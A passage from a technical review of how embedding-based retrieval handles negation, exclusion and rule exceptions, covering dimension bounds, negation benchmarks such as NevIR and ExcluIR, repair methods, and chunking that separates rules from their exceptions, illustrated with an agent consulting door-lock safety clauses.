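*Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much each word contributes to a sentence's embedding before and after contrastive training. It compared each word's contribution with its information gain, which is high if seeing the word changes what other words one expects in the sentence. "NLP" has a high information gain and "the" a low one. In the language model BERT with special-token pooling, information gain explained none of the variation in the words' contributions before contrastive training and about 31% afterward. For MPNet, the figure rose from under 1% to 22%. It fell slightly in one of the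 nine comparisons.

Words like "not" and "unless" occur in texts on every subject, so they should have low information gain and little weight. This is an inference, because Kurita and colleagues reported no figures for those words and did not test encoders built for retrieval. However, they found that training hardly changed the weight of some uninformative words, such as "with".

An embedding may encode a negation that the similarity score doesn't reflect. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines models that embed images and captions together. Adding "not" to the name of a concept moved the text embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. The paper attributes the failure to the scoring step. Cao's results also suggest this, because giving more weight to certain coordinates of existing embeddings improved negation detection without retraining the model.

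Training can also make an encoder more sensitive to negation. Truong and colleagues generated negated versions of 31,000 sentences and used them as hard negatives. The similarity between "real" and "a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, but the model's average score on a set of general retrieval tasks also fell, from 43 to 36. For an agent that looks up rules, this training may even make retrieval worse. The query "Should I release the door lock?" should retrieve both clauses that require release and clauses that forbid it. An encoder that places "shall not release" far from "shall release" could rank the prohibition lower. An encoder that is insensitive to "not" helps the agent find the prohibition, but the language model then has to identify it as a prohibition.

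### Cosine, dot product and distance give one ranking

With most current retrievers, combining the usual measures of closeness does not reveal a relation between two clauses that one measure does not show. These retrievers scale their embeddings to length 1, and for such vectors cosine similarity, the dot product and Euclidean distance all contain the same information.

Take a query $u$ and a chunk $r$, both of length 1, and let $c$ be their cosine similarity. The dot product $u \cdot r$ equals $c$, because the lengths in the denominator of the cosine are both 1. The squared distance is

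$$\lVert u - r\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2 - 2\,u\cdot r = 2 - 2c .$$

As $c$ rises, the distance falls, so the chunk with the highest cosine also has the highest dot product and the smallest distance. For the two-coordinate example from the start, with every vector scaled to length 1, the values are:

| Chunk | Cosine | Dot product | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 12 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.006 |
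| Weekly testing of fire doors | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.048 |
| Clause 31 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 1.059 |

Nguy had proposed a weighted sum of the three, with weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Written as measures of difference, they are $1-c$, $2(1-c)$ and $1-c$, so the sum is

$$\alpha(1-c) + 2\beta(1-c) + \gamma(1-c) = (\alpha + 2\beta + \gamma)(1-c).$$

This ranks the chunks exactly as cosine does, as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Merging the three rankings by reciprocal rank fusion would also give the same order, since the lists are identical.

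By the same formula, two vectors of length 1 that lie 0.31 apart have a cosine similarity of $1 - 0.31^2/2$, or about 0.95. A negation can therefore move an embedding by nearly a third of its length and still leave the two texts with a similarity score close to 1.

Without the scaling, the measures can disagree. In the raw coordinates, the query (4, 1) has a dot product of 13 with clause 12 and 8 with clause 31. Doubling clause 31's vector to (2, 8) would leave its cosine unchanged but raise its dot product to 16, higher than clause 12's. The dot product therefore reflects vector length, which the cosine ignores, but there is no reason to expect a clause's vector to be longer because the clause overrides something.

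### Which sets of clauses an embedding can return

The problem so far has been that the query does not point to clause 31. Separate research examines whether any query could, given where the chunks lie. If the embeddings have too few dimensions, no query can return certain sets of results. In the two-coordinate example, Schedule B would lie at (0, 1), since it is only a list. Scaled to length 1, the four chunks lie on a circle in the order clause 12, door testing, clause 31, Schedule B. A query can rank two of them above the others only if a straight line separates those two from the rest. The segment joining clauses 12 and 31 crosses the segment joining the other two chunks, so no straight line can separate the pairs. Therefore no query can have clauses 12 and 31 as its top two results, although a third coordinate could make this possible.

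Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general limit of this sort. Let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be document vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. A query vector $u$ of length 1 returns a set $S$ of $k$ documents with margin $\gamma$ if every document in $S$ outscores every other document by at least $2\gamma$:

$$\min_{i \in S}\, u \cdot v_i \;\ge\; \max_{j \notin S}\, u \cdot v_j + 2\gamma .$$

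If for every possible set of $k$ documents some query returns it with margin $\gamma$, then

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)} .$$

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space. Queries for two different sets must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, because each must retrieve a document that the other must not. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries therefore do not overlap. They all fit inside one ball of radius $1 + \gamma$, whose volume is $(1 + 1/\gamma)^d$ times that of a small ball. Since there are $\binom{n}{k}$ sets, each with its own query, $\binom{n}{k}$ is at most $(1 + 1/\gamma)^d$.

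With a margin of 0.1 and a million documents, the lower bound is 12 dimensions for sets of two and 52 for sets of ten. For a rulebook of 300 clauses and sets of ten, it is 18, far below the 384 dimensions of even a small embedding model. The best case can still need more dimensions than the bound. Weller and colleagues tested this for sets of two by removing the language model and letting an optimiser place the query and document vectors freely. For 100 documents, the optimiser needed 19 dimensions, while the formula gives 4.

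*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best margin possible with any number of dimensions is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, and that a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ is both necessary and sufficient to come close to it. For a fixed set size $k$, this number grows only with the logarithm of the collection size $n$, which helps explain why embeddings of a thousand dimensions can search billions of documents. However, the best possible margin shrinks as $k$ grows. At $k = 100$ it is about 0.05, so no number of dimensions would provide a margin of 0.1.

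In the first version of their paper, Weller and colleagues used a different argument, which did not require a margin. It relied on the sign rank of the table of relevant documents, which is, to within one, the number of dimensions needed for every relevant document to outscore every other document, even slightly. They have since moved this argument to an appendix and call it the weaker requirement, though some summaries still present it as the main result. It is weaker because $2k + 1$ dimensions are always enough, however large the collection. But for 50,000 documents and sets of two, the construction that Bangachev and colleagues analyse guarantees a margin of only about $7 \times 10^{-21}$, which is far smaller than the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic.

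These theorems concern which sets of documents a retriever can return, and none of them is about exceptions. They apply when a retriever must be able to return every possible set, but a rulebook search only has to return the sets of clauses that belong together in some real situation. Weller and colleagues also acknowledge that their result does not predict which types of combination will fail. The result therefore does not show why a search missed clause 31.

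### LIMIT, and what makes it hard

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, to test whether real models struggle with many combinations. It contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each question has two correct profiles, all drawn from the same 46. Those 46 profiles form 1,035 possible pairs, and the questions cover nearly all of them. The table gives recall in percent.

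| Retriever | Recall@2 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding, 4,096 dimensions | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding, 3,072 dimensions | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Promptriever, 4,096 dimensions | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, one vector per token | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | 85.7 | 93.6 |

BM25 does well because the question and the profile use the same word for the thing liked. When Weller and colleagues replaced those words with synonyms in a version with only the 46 profiles, BM25's score fell by about 89%. A language model given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one prompt answered every question correctly.

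Dimension is a poor explanation for the single-vector models' low scores. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that each question has two answers, so five dimensions suffice in principle. They attribute the low scores to unfamiliar material, since few real documents are long lists of unrelated likes. Further training on similar data raised one model's recall@10 from about 1% to 40%, but its recall@100 on ordinary web search dropped by more than 40%. Weller and colleagues had tried the same remedy, reached only 2.8%, and concluded that unfamiliar material was not the cause. The two groups used different models and divided the data differently, so the disagreement remains open.

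Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, distinguished two possible causes of retrieval failure, the document vectors and the query vectors. They kept the document vectors of 20 datasets fixed and, for each question, searched directly for a query vector that would retrieve the right documents. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors achieved a recall of at least 95%. The query vectors that real encoders produced rarely reached 50% and often stayed below 25%. Further training mostly led the encoders to memorize the training questions. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose relevant documents often share few keywords with the question, the larger model had a recall of 98% on its training questions and 25% on new ones.

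This fits the lock query better than the dimension theorems do. A real embedding space probably has a point close to both clause 12 and clause 31. But the encoder has to find that point from the query alone, and the query doesn't contain the information needed to locate it.

Wikum and colleagues also prove that learning to find such points can be extremely slow. In their search task, which a small neural network could perform perfectly, a learner that sees its training data only through averages, as many common training methods roughly do, would need exponentially many averages to beat random guessing. Changing one keyword in a query can completely change which documents are correct. Rules can be somewhat similar, since changing "lab 2.14" to "lab 2.13" reverses the answer for an empty lab. Still, the proof relies on an artificial pattern of keywords, and real rulebooks may be much easier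 to learn.

### Several vectors for each text

The ColBERT-style model in the table keeps one vector per token instead of pooling them. To score a chunk, it takes each query vector, finds the most similar vector in the chunk, and averages the results:

$$S(Q,D) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q}\,\max_{y \in D}\; x \cdot y ,$$

where $Q$ and $D$ are the sets of vectors for the query and the chunk. A rare word in the query can then match the same word in a long chunk, without the other words diluting it.

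*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) proved that single vectors sometimes need far more space to reproduce these scores. But a search engine only has to rank documents correctly. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, August 2026) showed that single vectors of moderate size can do this for the documents in Jayaram's example, but also proved that a similar gap exists for ranking.

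Their example uses queries with $m$ requirements, each of which a document can meet in any of $4m^2$ ways. A document is relevant if it meets every requirement in at least one way. Ranking all relevant documents first requires single vectors whose dimension grows exponentially with $m$, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows no faster than $m^6$. The result describes growth rates but gives no practical threshold. Even for $m = 2$, the construction uses vectors with about 770 million coordinates.

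Agarwal and colleagues built a shopping benchmark, ANDOR, from this pattern. A query might specify a garment in black, cream or brown, in denim or satin, and for office or beach wear, with seven to nine such requirements. They trained one model to produce both single-vector and multi-vector embeddings from the same data. The multi-vector embeddings had about twice the recall@2 of the single-vector ones and 62% higher recall@100. Each test query has only two correct products, so five dimensions would again be enough in principle. The experiment therefore shows that multi-vector models learn this kind of matching more easily, but it does not directly confirm the theorem.

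One can rewrite the complete rule for the door locks in the same form:

$$\text{Alarm} \land (\lnot\text{Listed} \lor \text{Inside}) \rightarrow \text{Release}$$

A multi-vector retriever may still miss the exception. In ANDOR, a product description contains the colours and fabrics named in the query, so the retriever can check each requirement against the text. Clause 31, however, mentions neither the alarm nor the lab. The retriever would store a vector for each token in the clause, but these vectors would all come from the clause's own text, and swapping the numbers of the fire rule and the plant-watering rule would not change any of them.

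## What tests of negation and exclusion show

An exception that restates its rule's situation is easy to find, but its embedding lies close to the rule's. Several benchmarks measure how well retrievers distinguish texts this similar and how well they handle queries that name something the user does not want. These benchmarks weren't designed for rules, but they show which kinds of retriever respond to a "not" and the drawbacks of making the others respond.

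### NevIR: two documents and two queries

Google Search once answered a query about seizures with a list of steps that included holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The web page it quoted had listed these as things not to do. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) uses this case to introduce a benchmark of 2,556 pairs of documents that differ in a negation. Each pair comes from an earlier reading-comprehension dataset and consists of a paragraph containing a negation and a version in which someone had undone the negation or changed its scope. For each document, paid workers then wrote a query that it could answer and the other document in the pair could not.

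In the first document of one pair, steel replaced nickel in coinage "except in the United States and Canada". In the second, it replaced nickel there too. One query asks which countries did not replace nickel, and the other asks which did.

A retriever gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ordering would succeed in a quarter of cases ($\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12$), yet most of the retrievers that Weller and colleagues tested scored well below 25%. To see how this can happen, let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the embeddings of the two queries, $v_1$ and $v_2$ those of the documents, and $\Delta = v_1 - v_2$. A dense retriever gets the pair right when

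$$u_1 \cdot \Delta > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad u_2 \cdot \Delta < 0 .$$

If the "not" hardly changes the encoder's output, then $u_1 \approx u_2$, the two products nearly always have the same sign, and the same document ranks first for both queries. A retriever that ignores negation therefore gets close to 0% of pairs right. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system merging dense, learned sparse and BM25 scores ordered the two documents correctly for 52.3% of single queries but for only 10.8% of pairs.

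In *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues repeated the original experiments with nearly identical results and also tested newer models. The table gives the lowest and highest pairwise accuracy, in percent, for each type of retriever.

| Type | 2023 models | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25 | |
| Word matching (TF-IDF, a relative of BM25) | 2.0 | |
| Learned sparse (a language model weights the words) | 8.0–8.7 | 9.9 |
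| Dense, one vector per text | 6.8–11.1 | 6.8–39.0 |
| One vector per token (ColBERT) | 13.0–19.7 | |
| Cross-encoders | 22.4–50.6 | 31.6–65.2 |
| Language models that order a list | | 11.4–77.3 |

The score for word matching is low by design, because the workers could not use any word that appeared in only one of the two documents. The score therefore doesn't show how well lexical search would do on an ordinary rulebook. People find the task easy, and three annotators who each ranked ten pairs made no mistakes.

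In every case Weller and colleagues inspected for the first version of ColBERT, no query token had a negation word as its best match. The word that distinguished the documents therefore did not directly contribute to the score. Cross-encoders did better, but when they failed, they tended to rank the document with the negation higher for both queries.

The last row of the table covers listwise rerankers, which are language models that receive all the candidates in one prompt and put them in order. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 70.1%, and its small reasoning model o3-mini scored 77.3%. Size helped, but models of about seven billion parameters still ranged from 30% to 46%. Among the cross-encoders, a Jina model with 278 million parameters beat one ten times as large. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that the Jina model's training data contained more or better examples of negation, but Jina has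 not published that data.

Including five worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score to 76.9% but lowered the smaller Mistral model's from 46.3% to 39.0%. GPT-4o and o3-mini's remaining errors were often on harder items. In one, the query was about whether an event was officially organised, and the documents differed over whether the exhibitions were formal or informal. These models are from early 2025 or earlier, so a current frontier model would probably do better.

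Bian and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-14B, grade each of the top 20 passages separately from 0 to 4, where 4 meant that the passage explicitly satisfied every condition in the query. They used the merged scores to break ties. Pairwise accuracy rose from 10.8% to 59.0%, while the cross-encoder BGE reached 43.4% on the same passages. For 571 of the 2,736 queries, Qwen gave both documents a 4, although only one answered the query.

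### ExcluIR: a query that names what it does not want

*ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the negation in the query instead. One query asks who was involved in the 2001 film *Blow* aside from Bob Dylan. The right document describes the film, and the wrong one describes a Dylan song on its soundtrack. ChatGPT wrote the queries from pairs of related Wikipedia passages, and 17 workers checked or corrected the 3,452 queries in the benchmark. The collection has 90,406 documents.

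The main measure is the share of queries for which the right document ranks above the excluded one, so random ordering scores 50%. The researchers trained most of the models on ordinary question-answering data, then repeated the training with 70,293 exclusion queries added. The ranges in the table cover several models and two sources of ordinary data.

| Type | Ordinary training (%) | With exclusion queries added (%) |
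|---|---|---|
| BM25 (needs no training) | 53 | |
| Dense, one vector per text | 54–68 | 61–70 |
| One vector per token (ColBERT) | 56–60 | 60 |
| Generative retrieval | 51–60 | 69–78 |
| Ready-made cross-encoders | 50–71 | |

BM25 scores the excluded document higher because it contains the words "Bob Dylan". ColBERT has the same weakness, since "Dylan" in the query has a perfect match in the document and "aside from" has no good one. In generative retrieval, a model writes out the title or a phrase of the document it is looking for. The model can consult every word of the query at each step, and Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason it learns exclusion so well. But they note that generative retrievers adapt poorly to documents outside their training data, which is a serious drawback for a rulebook that changes.

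Zhang and colleagues also present a proof that dense retrievers struggle with exclusion when the two documents have similar embeddings. It assumes that the documents' cosine similarity is above $1 - \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ below about 0.17, and that some query scores one document at least $1 - \varepsilon$ higher than the other. No vectors of length 1 can satisfy both assumptions. For any query $u$,

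$$|u \cdot (v_1 - v_2)| \;\le\; \lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert \;<\; \sqrt{2\varepsilon} ,$$

which is less than 0.59, whereas $1 - \varepsilon$ is more than 0.82. The proof therefore applies to no actual retriever. The inequality itself is still useful, because it shows that two documents with a similarity of 0.95 can differ in score by at most about 0.32. A much smaller difference would be enough to rank them correctly, if the encoder placed the query on the right side.

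A related benchmark, QUEST, contains queries that combine sets, such as a request for the members of one category that do not belong to another. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026) points out that a single query vector makes it hard to enforce several conditions independently. It also cites evidence from QUEST that standard contrastive training fails on negative conditions.

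### Which kinds of negation are hard

English can express a negation without "not", and a retriever may handle one form better than another. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, distinguish these types:

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Sentential | no, not, none |
| Exceptors | besides, other than |
| Quantifiers | "all doors lock" against "some doors do not lock" |
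| Affixal | unsafe, non-toxic, careless |
| Implicit | refuse, deny, lack |
| Contrasting | slow against fast |

GPT-4o mini generated two datasets covering all the types, with 1,505 and 1,479 items. Each item has two queries and two documents, as in NevIR, so random guessing again scores 25%. In the "free" dataset, the model wrote the second document as an answer to the second query. In the "controlled" dataset, it created the second document by removing the negation from the first, so the two are more alike.

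On the free dataset, BM25 and nearly all the dense retrievers did poorly on every type, while ColBERT, most of the cross-encoders and most of the language models did well. Exceptors were significantly harder than every other type. This matters for rules because exceptors are the type closest to the "except" and "other than" in statutes. But some of the difficulty may come from the test items. Two annotators who checked 5% of the data disagreed most about the exceptors, and people identified the right documents in only about 66% of the items, so that may be the highest meaningful score for a model on these datasets.

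NevIR's validation set contains few exceptors. Petcu and colleagues used a language model to sort its 225 pairs by the taxonomy and found 79 sentential, 54 affixal and 44 implicit negations. Another 31 had no negation that fitted the taxonomy, and only 17 were of any other type, including exceptors. But they used the same method on ExcluIR and classed more than 81% of its queries as exclusions. A high score on NevIR is therefore weak evidence that a retriever can handle "except".

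### Training on negation

Training retrievers on pairs like these improves their results on the benchmark but makes ordinary search worse, as it did for Truong and colleagues. The loss can be severe. Petcu and colleagues trained a retriever on NevIR and tested it on both NevIR and MS MARCO, a collection of real web-search queries.

| Passes through the training data | NevIR pairwise accuracy | MRR@10 on MS MARCO |
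|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.35 |
| 6 | 51% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 52% | 0.06 |

Van den Elsen and colleagues found that, after training, the same retriever no longer matched exact terms reliably, and for a query about one well-known person it ranked documents about others higher. A search that depends on lab numbers would work less well as a result. Much of the damage can be avoided by choosing when to stop training based on the average of the NevIR and MS MARCO scores. The retriever then scored 48.9% on NevIR, against 50.1% at its best, and 0.20 instead of 0.06 on MS MARCO. A cross-encoder treated in the same way kept its 71% on NevIR and scored 0.30 instead of 0.16 on MS MARCO.

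Training on one benchmark mostly does not help on the other. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained four types of model on NevIR and tested them on ExcluIR, then did the reverse. Only the cross-encoder, MonoT5-base, improved on the benchmark it had not trained on. They attribute this partly to its size and partly to the way a cross-encoder reads query and document together. Both explanations are incomplete, because the Mistral reranker in the same experiment is about thirty times as large and also reads them together, yet it did not improve. Training on both datasets at once gave every model its best or nearly its best score on each. This suggests that a retriever would need training examples of statutory exceptions to handle them.

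The choice of negation words used in training also matters. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained language models to predict from one Wikipedia sentence whether the next would contain a negation. They used 214 negation words and phrases, including "unable", "forbid" and "with the exception of". On a reading-comprehension test, the model BERT improved from 46.8% to 50.1% after training on affixal negations such as "unable", to 48.9% after training on multi-word phrases, and to 48.3% after training on single words such as "not". The gains are small, but this training doesn't require anyone to write opposing documents.

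Yin, Tang and Du (2026), in *CoDeR*, avoid retraining the main retriever. They leave it unchanged and train a second encoder to judge whether a document satisfies the query's condition. In the simpler of two versions, the final score is

$$f(q,d) = \alpha\, s_T(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\, s_C(q,d),$$

where $s_T$ measures similarity of topic, $s_C$ measures compatibility with the condition, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The system drops any document whose $s_C$ falls below a threshold. The researchers then counted how often the wrong document appeared in the results. On ExcluIR, it was in the top two for 96% of queries with the ordinary dense retriever and for 48% with this version of CoDeR. On NevIR, the figure fell from 37% to 29%. In the top ten on NevIR, it only fell from 90% to 86%. The second encoder had trained on other queries from both benchmarks, so the results do not show that it would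 work on new material. Performance on ordinary search tasks stayed close to that of the unmodified retriever.

### Subtracting the excluded idea

Some repairs need no training at all. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, have GPT-4o mini read a query and write a short second query for whatever the user wants to avoid, which they call the trap. For a question about the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport", the trap is the name of the Dayton airport. The system then scores each document $d$ by

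$$S(d) = s(d, q) - \beta\, s(d, q_{\text{trap}}) .$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, rescaled for each query to run from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 0$ this is an ordinary dense search.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on ExcluIR with four embedding models. The violation rate is the share of queries for which the excluded document ranks in the top five. These are the results for OpenAI's smaller embedding model, in percent.

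| $\beta$ | Recall@5 | Violation@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8 | 87.9 |
| 0.1 | 93.8 | 79.6 |
| 0.3 | 93.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.5 | 92.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 | 90.5 | 7.9 |
| 1.0 | 79.9 | 3.6 |

A penalty of up to about 0.3 removes many excluded documents with almost no loss of recall. At that setting, the violation rate, averaged over several cut-offs, fell by 30 to 33 percentage points for all four models, while recall fell by less than one point. Stronger penalties begin to remove right answers. Some of these mention the excluded thing in passing, like a film page that lists an unwanted actor. Others are about something closely related to it, such as another adaptation of the same work.

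Much of the benefit comes from no longer searching for the excluded name, which was the main reason the excluded document ranked high. When Kim and colleagues deleted the exclusion from the query and subtracted nothing, the violation rate fell from 87.9% to 30.1%, with recall at 92.7%, about what E-SENS achieves with a $\beta$ between 0.4 and 0.5.

The penalty is less effective when the query contains a plain "not" and names nothing to exclude. On 323 such questions from another dataset, a $\beta$ of 0.3 lowered the same embedding model's violation rate only from 99.4% to 96.6%. Raising $\beta$ to 0.9 lowered it to 23% but cut recall from 97% to 81%. That collection had only 646 documents, so both members of a pair would nearly always reach the top five, but the trade-off is still much worse than on ExcluIR.

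*NSFL* (2026) applies a similar subtraction to NevIR. If $q_1$ is the plain query and $q_2$ its negated twin, the new score for the negated query is

$$S'(q_2, d) = 2\,S(q_2, d) - S(q_1, d).$$

This ranks documents in the same order as $S(q_2,d) - \tfrac12 S(q_1,d)$, which is E-SENS without the rescaling, with a $\beta$ of 0.5 and the plain query as the trap. In the notation used for NevIR above, the negated query now succeeds when

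$$u_2 \cdot \Delta < \tfrac12\, u_1 \cdot \Delta .$$

With this method, the negated query can still be closer to the first document than to the second, as long as the margin is less than half the plain query's. Pairwise accuracy rose by 19 to 25 points, so the embeddings did contain some information about the negation. But the method needs a plain version of every negated query. NevIR supplies these, but with real users a language model would have to write them.

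### How far the scores carry over to rules

A search for rules can involve three different tasks, and these benchmarks cover only two of them.

| Task | Example | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| The query contains a negation | "Which locks do I release in a fire, other than the main entrance?" | ExcluIR, QUEST, NevIR |
| A document contains a negation | "The assistant shall not release a door lock in lab 2.14 when a fire alarm is sounding." | NevIR |
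| One document defeats another | Clause 31 disapplies clause 12 | None of them |

Like NevIR, the datasets from Petcu and colleagues test the first two together. The lock query contains no negation, so a system with a perfect score on ExcluIR would have no advantage on it, and E-SENS would have nothing to subtract.

Results on the second task apply better to safety rules, but the measure of success is different. NevIR scores a retriever on whether it ranks one document above its opposite, whereas an agent that has to apply a rule and its exception needs both. Bian and colleagues searched a full collection and recorded where each document ranked. Their merged search got only 10.8% of the pairs right, but it put both documents in the top ten for 2,547 of the 2,736 queries (93%), which is a good result for a rulebook search.

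Training for the benchmark can make retrieval worse. Bian and colleagues trained a ranker on only the two opposed documents for each query. It ordered the two correctly for 56.6% of queries, up from 52.3%, but the average rank of the right document fell from 4 to 92, because the ranker was never trained to rank either document above the rest of the collection. Both documents reached the top ten for only 64 queries. Reranking the top 20 with BGE or Qwen was safer, since the right document moved up and its opposite stayed at an average rank between 3 and 5.

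In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether a search returns both sides. They had a language model take documents that supported a claim and rewrite the relevant sentence to support the opposite. For example, a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" became "often remains elevated". This produced about 63,000 pairs of texts, each pair competing for the same search query. Where the edit was smallest, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% and 56% for two recent dense retrievers.

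Abrishamchian and colleagues treat this as a strength of BM25, a sign that it can distinguish the two texts. But the query did not specify either version, and BM25 does not model negation, so the edit probably removed words that the query contained. For finding exceptions, a result near 50% is better, because it means the contradicting text ranks about as high as the original. When the researchers added the rewritten documents to the collection, the share of all claims covered by the top 20 results fell by 14.5 percentage points for BM25 and 18 for the dense retrievers. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the same number of results had to cover up to twice as many claims.

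Methods that push down unwanted content could push down exceptions too. Suppose the assistant's query were "The fire alarm is sounding in lab 2.14, which is not a biosafety lab. Should I release the door lock?" E-SENS might well choose "biosafety lab" as the trap. Suppose also that the rulebook kept doors locked in "biosafety labs and any room that shares their ventilation", and that lab 2.14 was such a room. With invented similarities and a $\beta$ of 0.3, the scores would be:

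| Clause | Similarity to query | Similarity to trap | E-SENS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to release locks | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Exception for biosafety labs and connected rooms | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Weekly testing of fire doors | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

The exception drops from second place to third, below an irrelevant clause, and a system that kept only the top two results would lose it. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested their methods on rules and exceptions. CoDeR's threshold poses a similar risk because it removes documents altogether. Yin and colleagues warn that their method may demote relevant documents when a condition is implicit or ambiguous, and advise further checks in medical and legal searches. A developer could limit the danger by applying such penalties only to searches for facts, not to searches for rules.

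The closest thing to a test of the third task is *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, 2026), which describes a system that looks for evidence for and against biomedical claims. A complex dense retrieval design almost never placed contradicting evidence near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023. A design based on BM25, which matches words, scored 0.750 on contradicting evidence and 0.810 on supporting evidence. Word matching can succeed on this task because a study that contradicts a claim about a drug usually names the drug. Clause 31 never mentions fire alarms, so neither design would have much to match.

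## Exceptions separated from their rules by chunking and cross-references

The negation benchmarks supply ready-made passages, most of which make sense on their own. A working system must first split its rulebook into chunks, and this can put a rule in one chunk and its exception in another. Even a chunk that contains a whole clause may depend on text elsewhere.

### Where the cut falls

Suppose the drafter had written the lab exemption as a proviso to clause 12, and the software cut the rulebook after a fixed number of tokens. One chunk could end and the next begin like this:

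> ...The assistant shall release a door lock when a fire alarm is sounding,

> provided that the door does not lead to lab 2.14 or 2.15. Clause 13. The assistant shall...

The first chunk reads as a complete instruction, and a model that received only this chunk would open the lab. The second chunk contains a condition without the duty it limits, and its embedding mostly reflects the subject of clause 13.

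Overlap between chunks makes such cuts rarer. Let each chunk have $C$ tokens and share $o$ of them with the next, so that a new chunk starts every $C-o$ tokens. A passage of $L$ tokens that begins $r$ tokens after the latest chunk start fits into that chunk only if $r + L \le C$. If all $C-o$ values of $r$ are equally likely, the probability that no chunk contains the whole passage is

$$\frac{L-o-1}{C-o} \qquad \text{for } o < L \le C,$$

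and zero for shorter passages.

| Chunk size and overlap | 32-token sentence | 100-token provision |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens, no overlap | 12% | 39% |
| 256 tokens, overlap of 64 | 0% | 18% |
| 800 tokens, overlap of 400 (OpenAI's defaults) | 0% | 0% |

Overlap between chunks keeps a rule and its exception together only if they are close in the text. The lockout duty and its note on minor adjustments are more than 700 words apart, so they would probably not appear in the same chunk, even one of 800 tokens.

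Splitting a document between clauses keeps sentences whole but can still separate an exception from its rule. If a model receives "Clause 12 does not apply to the premises listed in Schedule B" without clause 12, it can't determine what the labs are exempt from. Drafters often use even shorter references. If the exemption were the second paragraph of clause 12, it would probably begin "Paragraph (1) does not apply". An exact search for "clause 12" would miss that text, and the reference doesn't identify the clause because many clauses have a paragraph (1).

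Prior, Milanova and Schultz (2026), in *Chunking German Legal Code*, give an example of chunking that separated an exception from its rule. Under section 112 of the German Civil Code, a minor with permission to run a business can enter into the transactions that the business involves. The next sentence excludes transactions for which the minor's legal representative would need a family court's approval. A language model that chose the chunk boundaries placed one between these two sentences, so the exception became the start of a chunk that was mostly about minors in employment.

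Prior and Schultz's team compared 21 ways of dividing and indexing the code, using 525 questions from laypeople. Recall@10 was 47% when indexing by subsection and 46% by whole section, which was not a significant difference. Fixed-length and model-chosen chunks did worst. But the system always traced a retrieved chunk back to the full section or sections it came from, so a search that matched a rule in one subsection was also counted as finding the exception in the next. The scores therefore do not measure how often a split would have misled a reader. The same step is an easy precaution for developers, who can search small units and then give the model the whole section, but it would not bring in clause 31, which is separate from clause 12.

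Chunking did little harm in a test on Indian government rules. Singh (2026), in *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a language model to write 800 questions and marked the text needed to answer each one. At least 98% of this text survived in some chunk with every combination of software and chunking method, so nearly all the differences in results came from ranking. However, each question drew on at most two passages, and the check looked for each piece of text separately, so a rule and its exception would both have counted as preserved even if they were in different chunks. Ranking was especially poor for questions labelled as negative, for which BM25 found only 45% of the needed text in its top five results, its lowest score for any type of question.

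### Items without their opening words

Chunking can keep every word of a list item but separate it from the text needed to understand it. De Martim calls this failure "mereological blindness", after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. The example is again Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution. A user asks whether religious organisations are exempt from taxes, and the search returns only the list item that names them. The item matches the question well but does not answer it, because the ban on levying taxes is in the text above the item. Without that text, the user can't tell whether the organisations listed are exempt or must pay.

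According to de Martim, this can happen in two ways. The index may store items as if they were independent, or it may record what each item belongs to while the search ignores that record. De Martim proposes three tests for a retrieval system:

- A request for every item under a heading should return all of them, instead of stopping at the top k.
- Each fragment should arrive with the clauses that govern it, or at least with a warning that it is incomplete.
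- A search limited to one part of a law should bring in outside text only through a recorded legal link, never through similarity alone.

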